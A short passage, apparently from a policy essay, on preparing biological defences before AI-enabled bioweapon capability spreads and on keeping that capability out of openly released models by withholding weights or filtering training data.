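Such preparations have to be in place before the ability spreads, and governments have to pay for them before anyone has seen an attack. They also protect against natural diseases, which makes the spending easier to justify. Pilz and colleagues accept that governments may have to keep the ability from spreading where no defence would be good enough or fast enough. For local models, that means acting before anyone publishes the weights, either by withholding them or by leaving the dangerous biology out of the training data.
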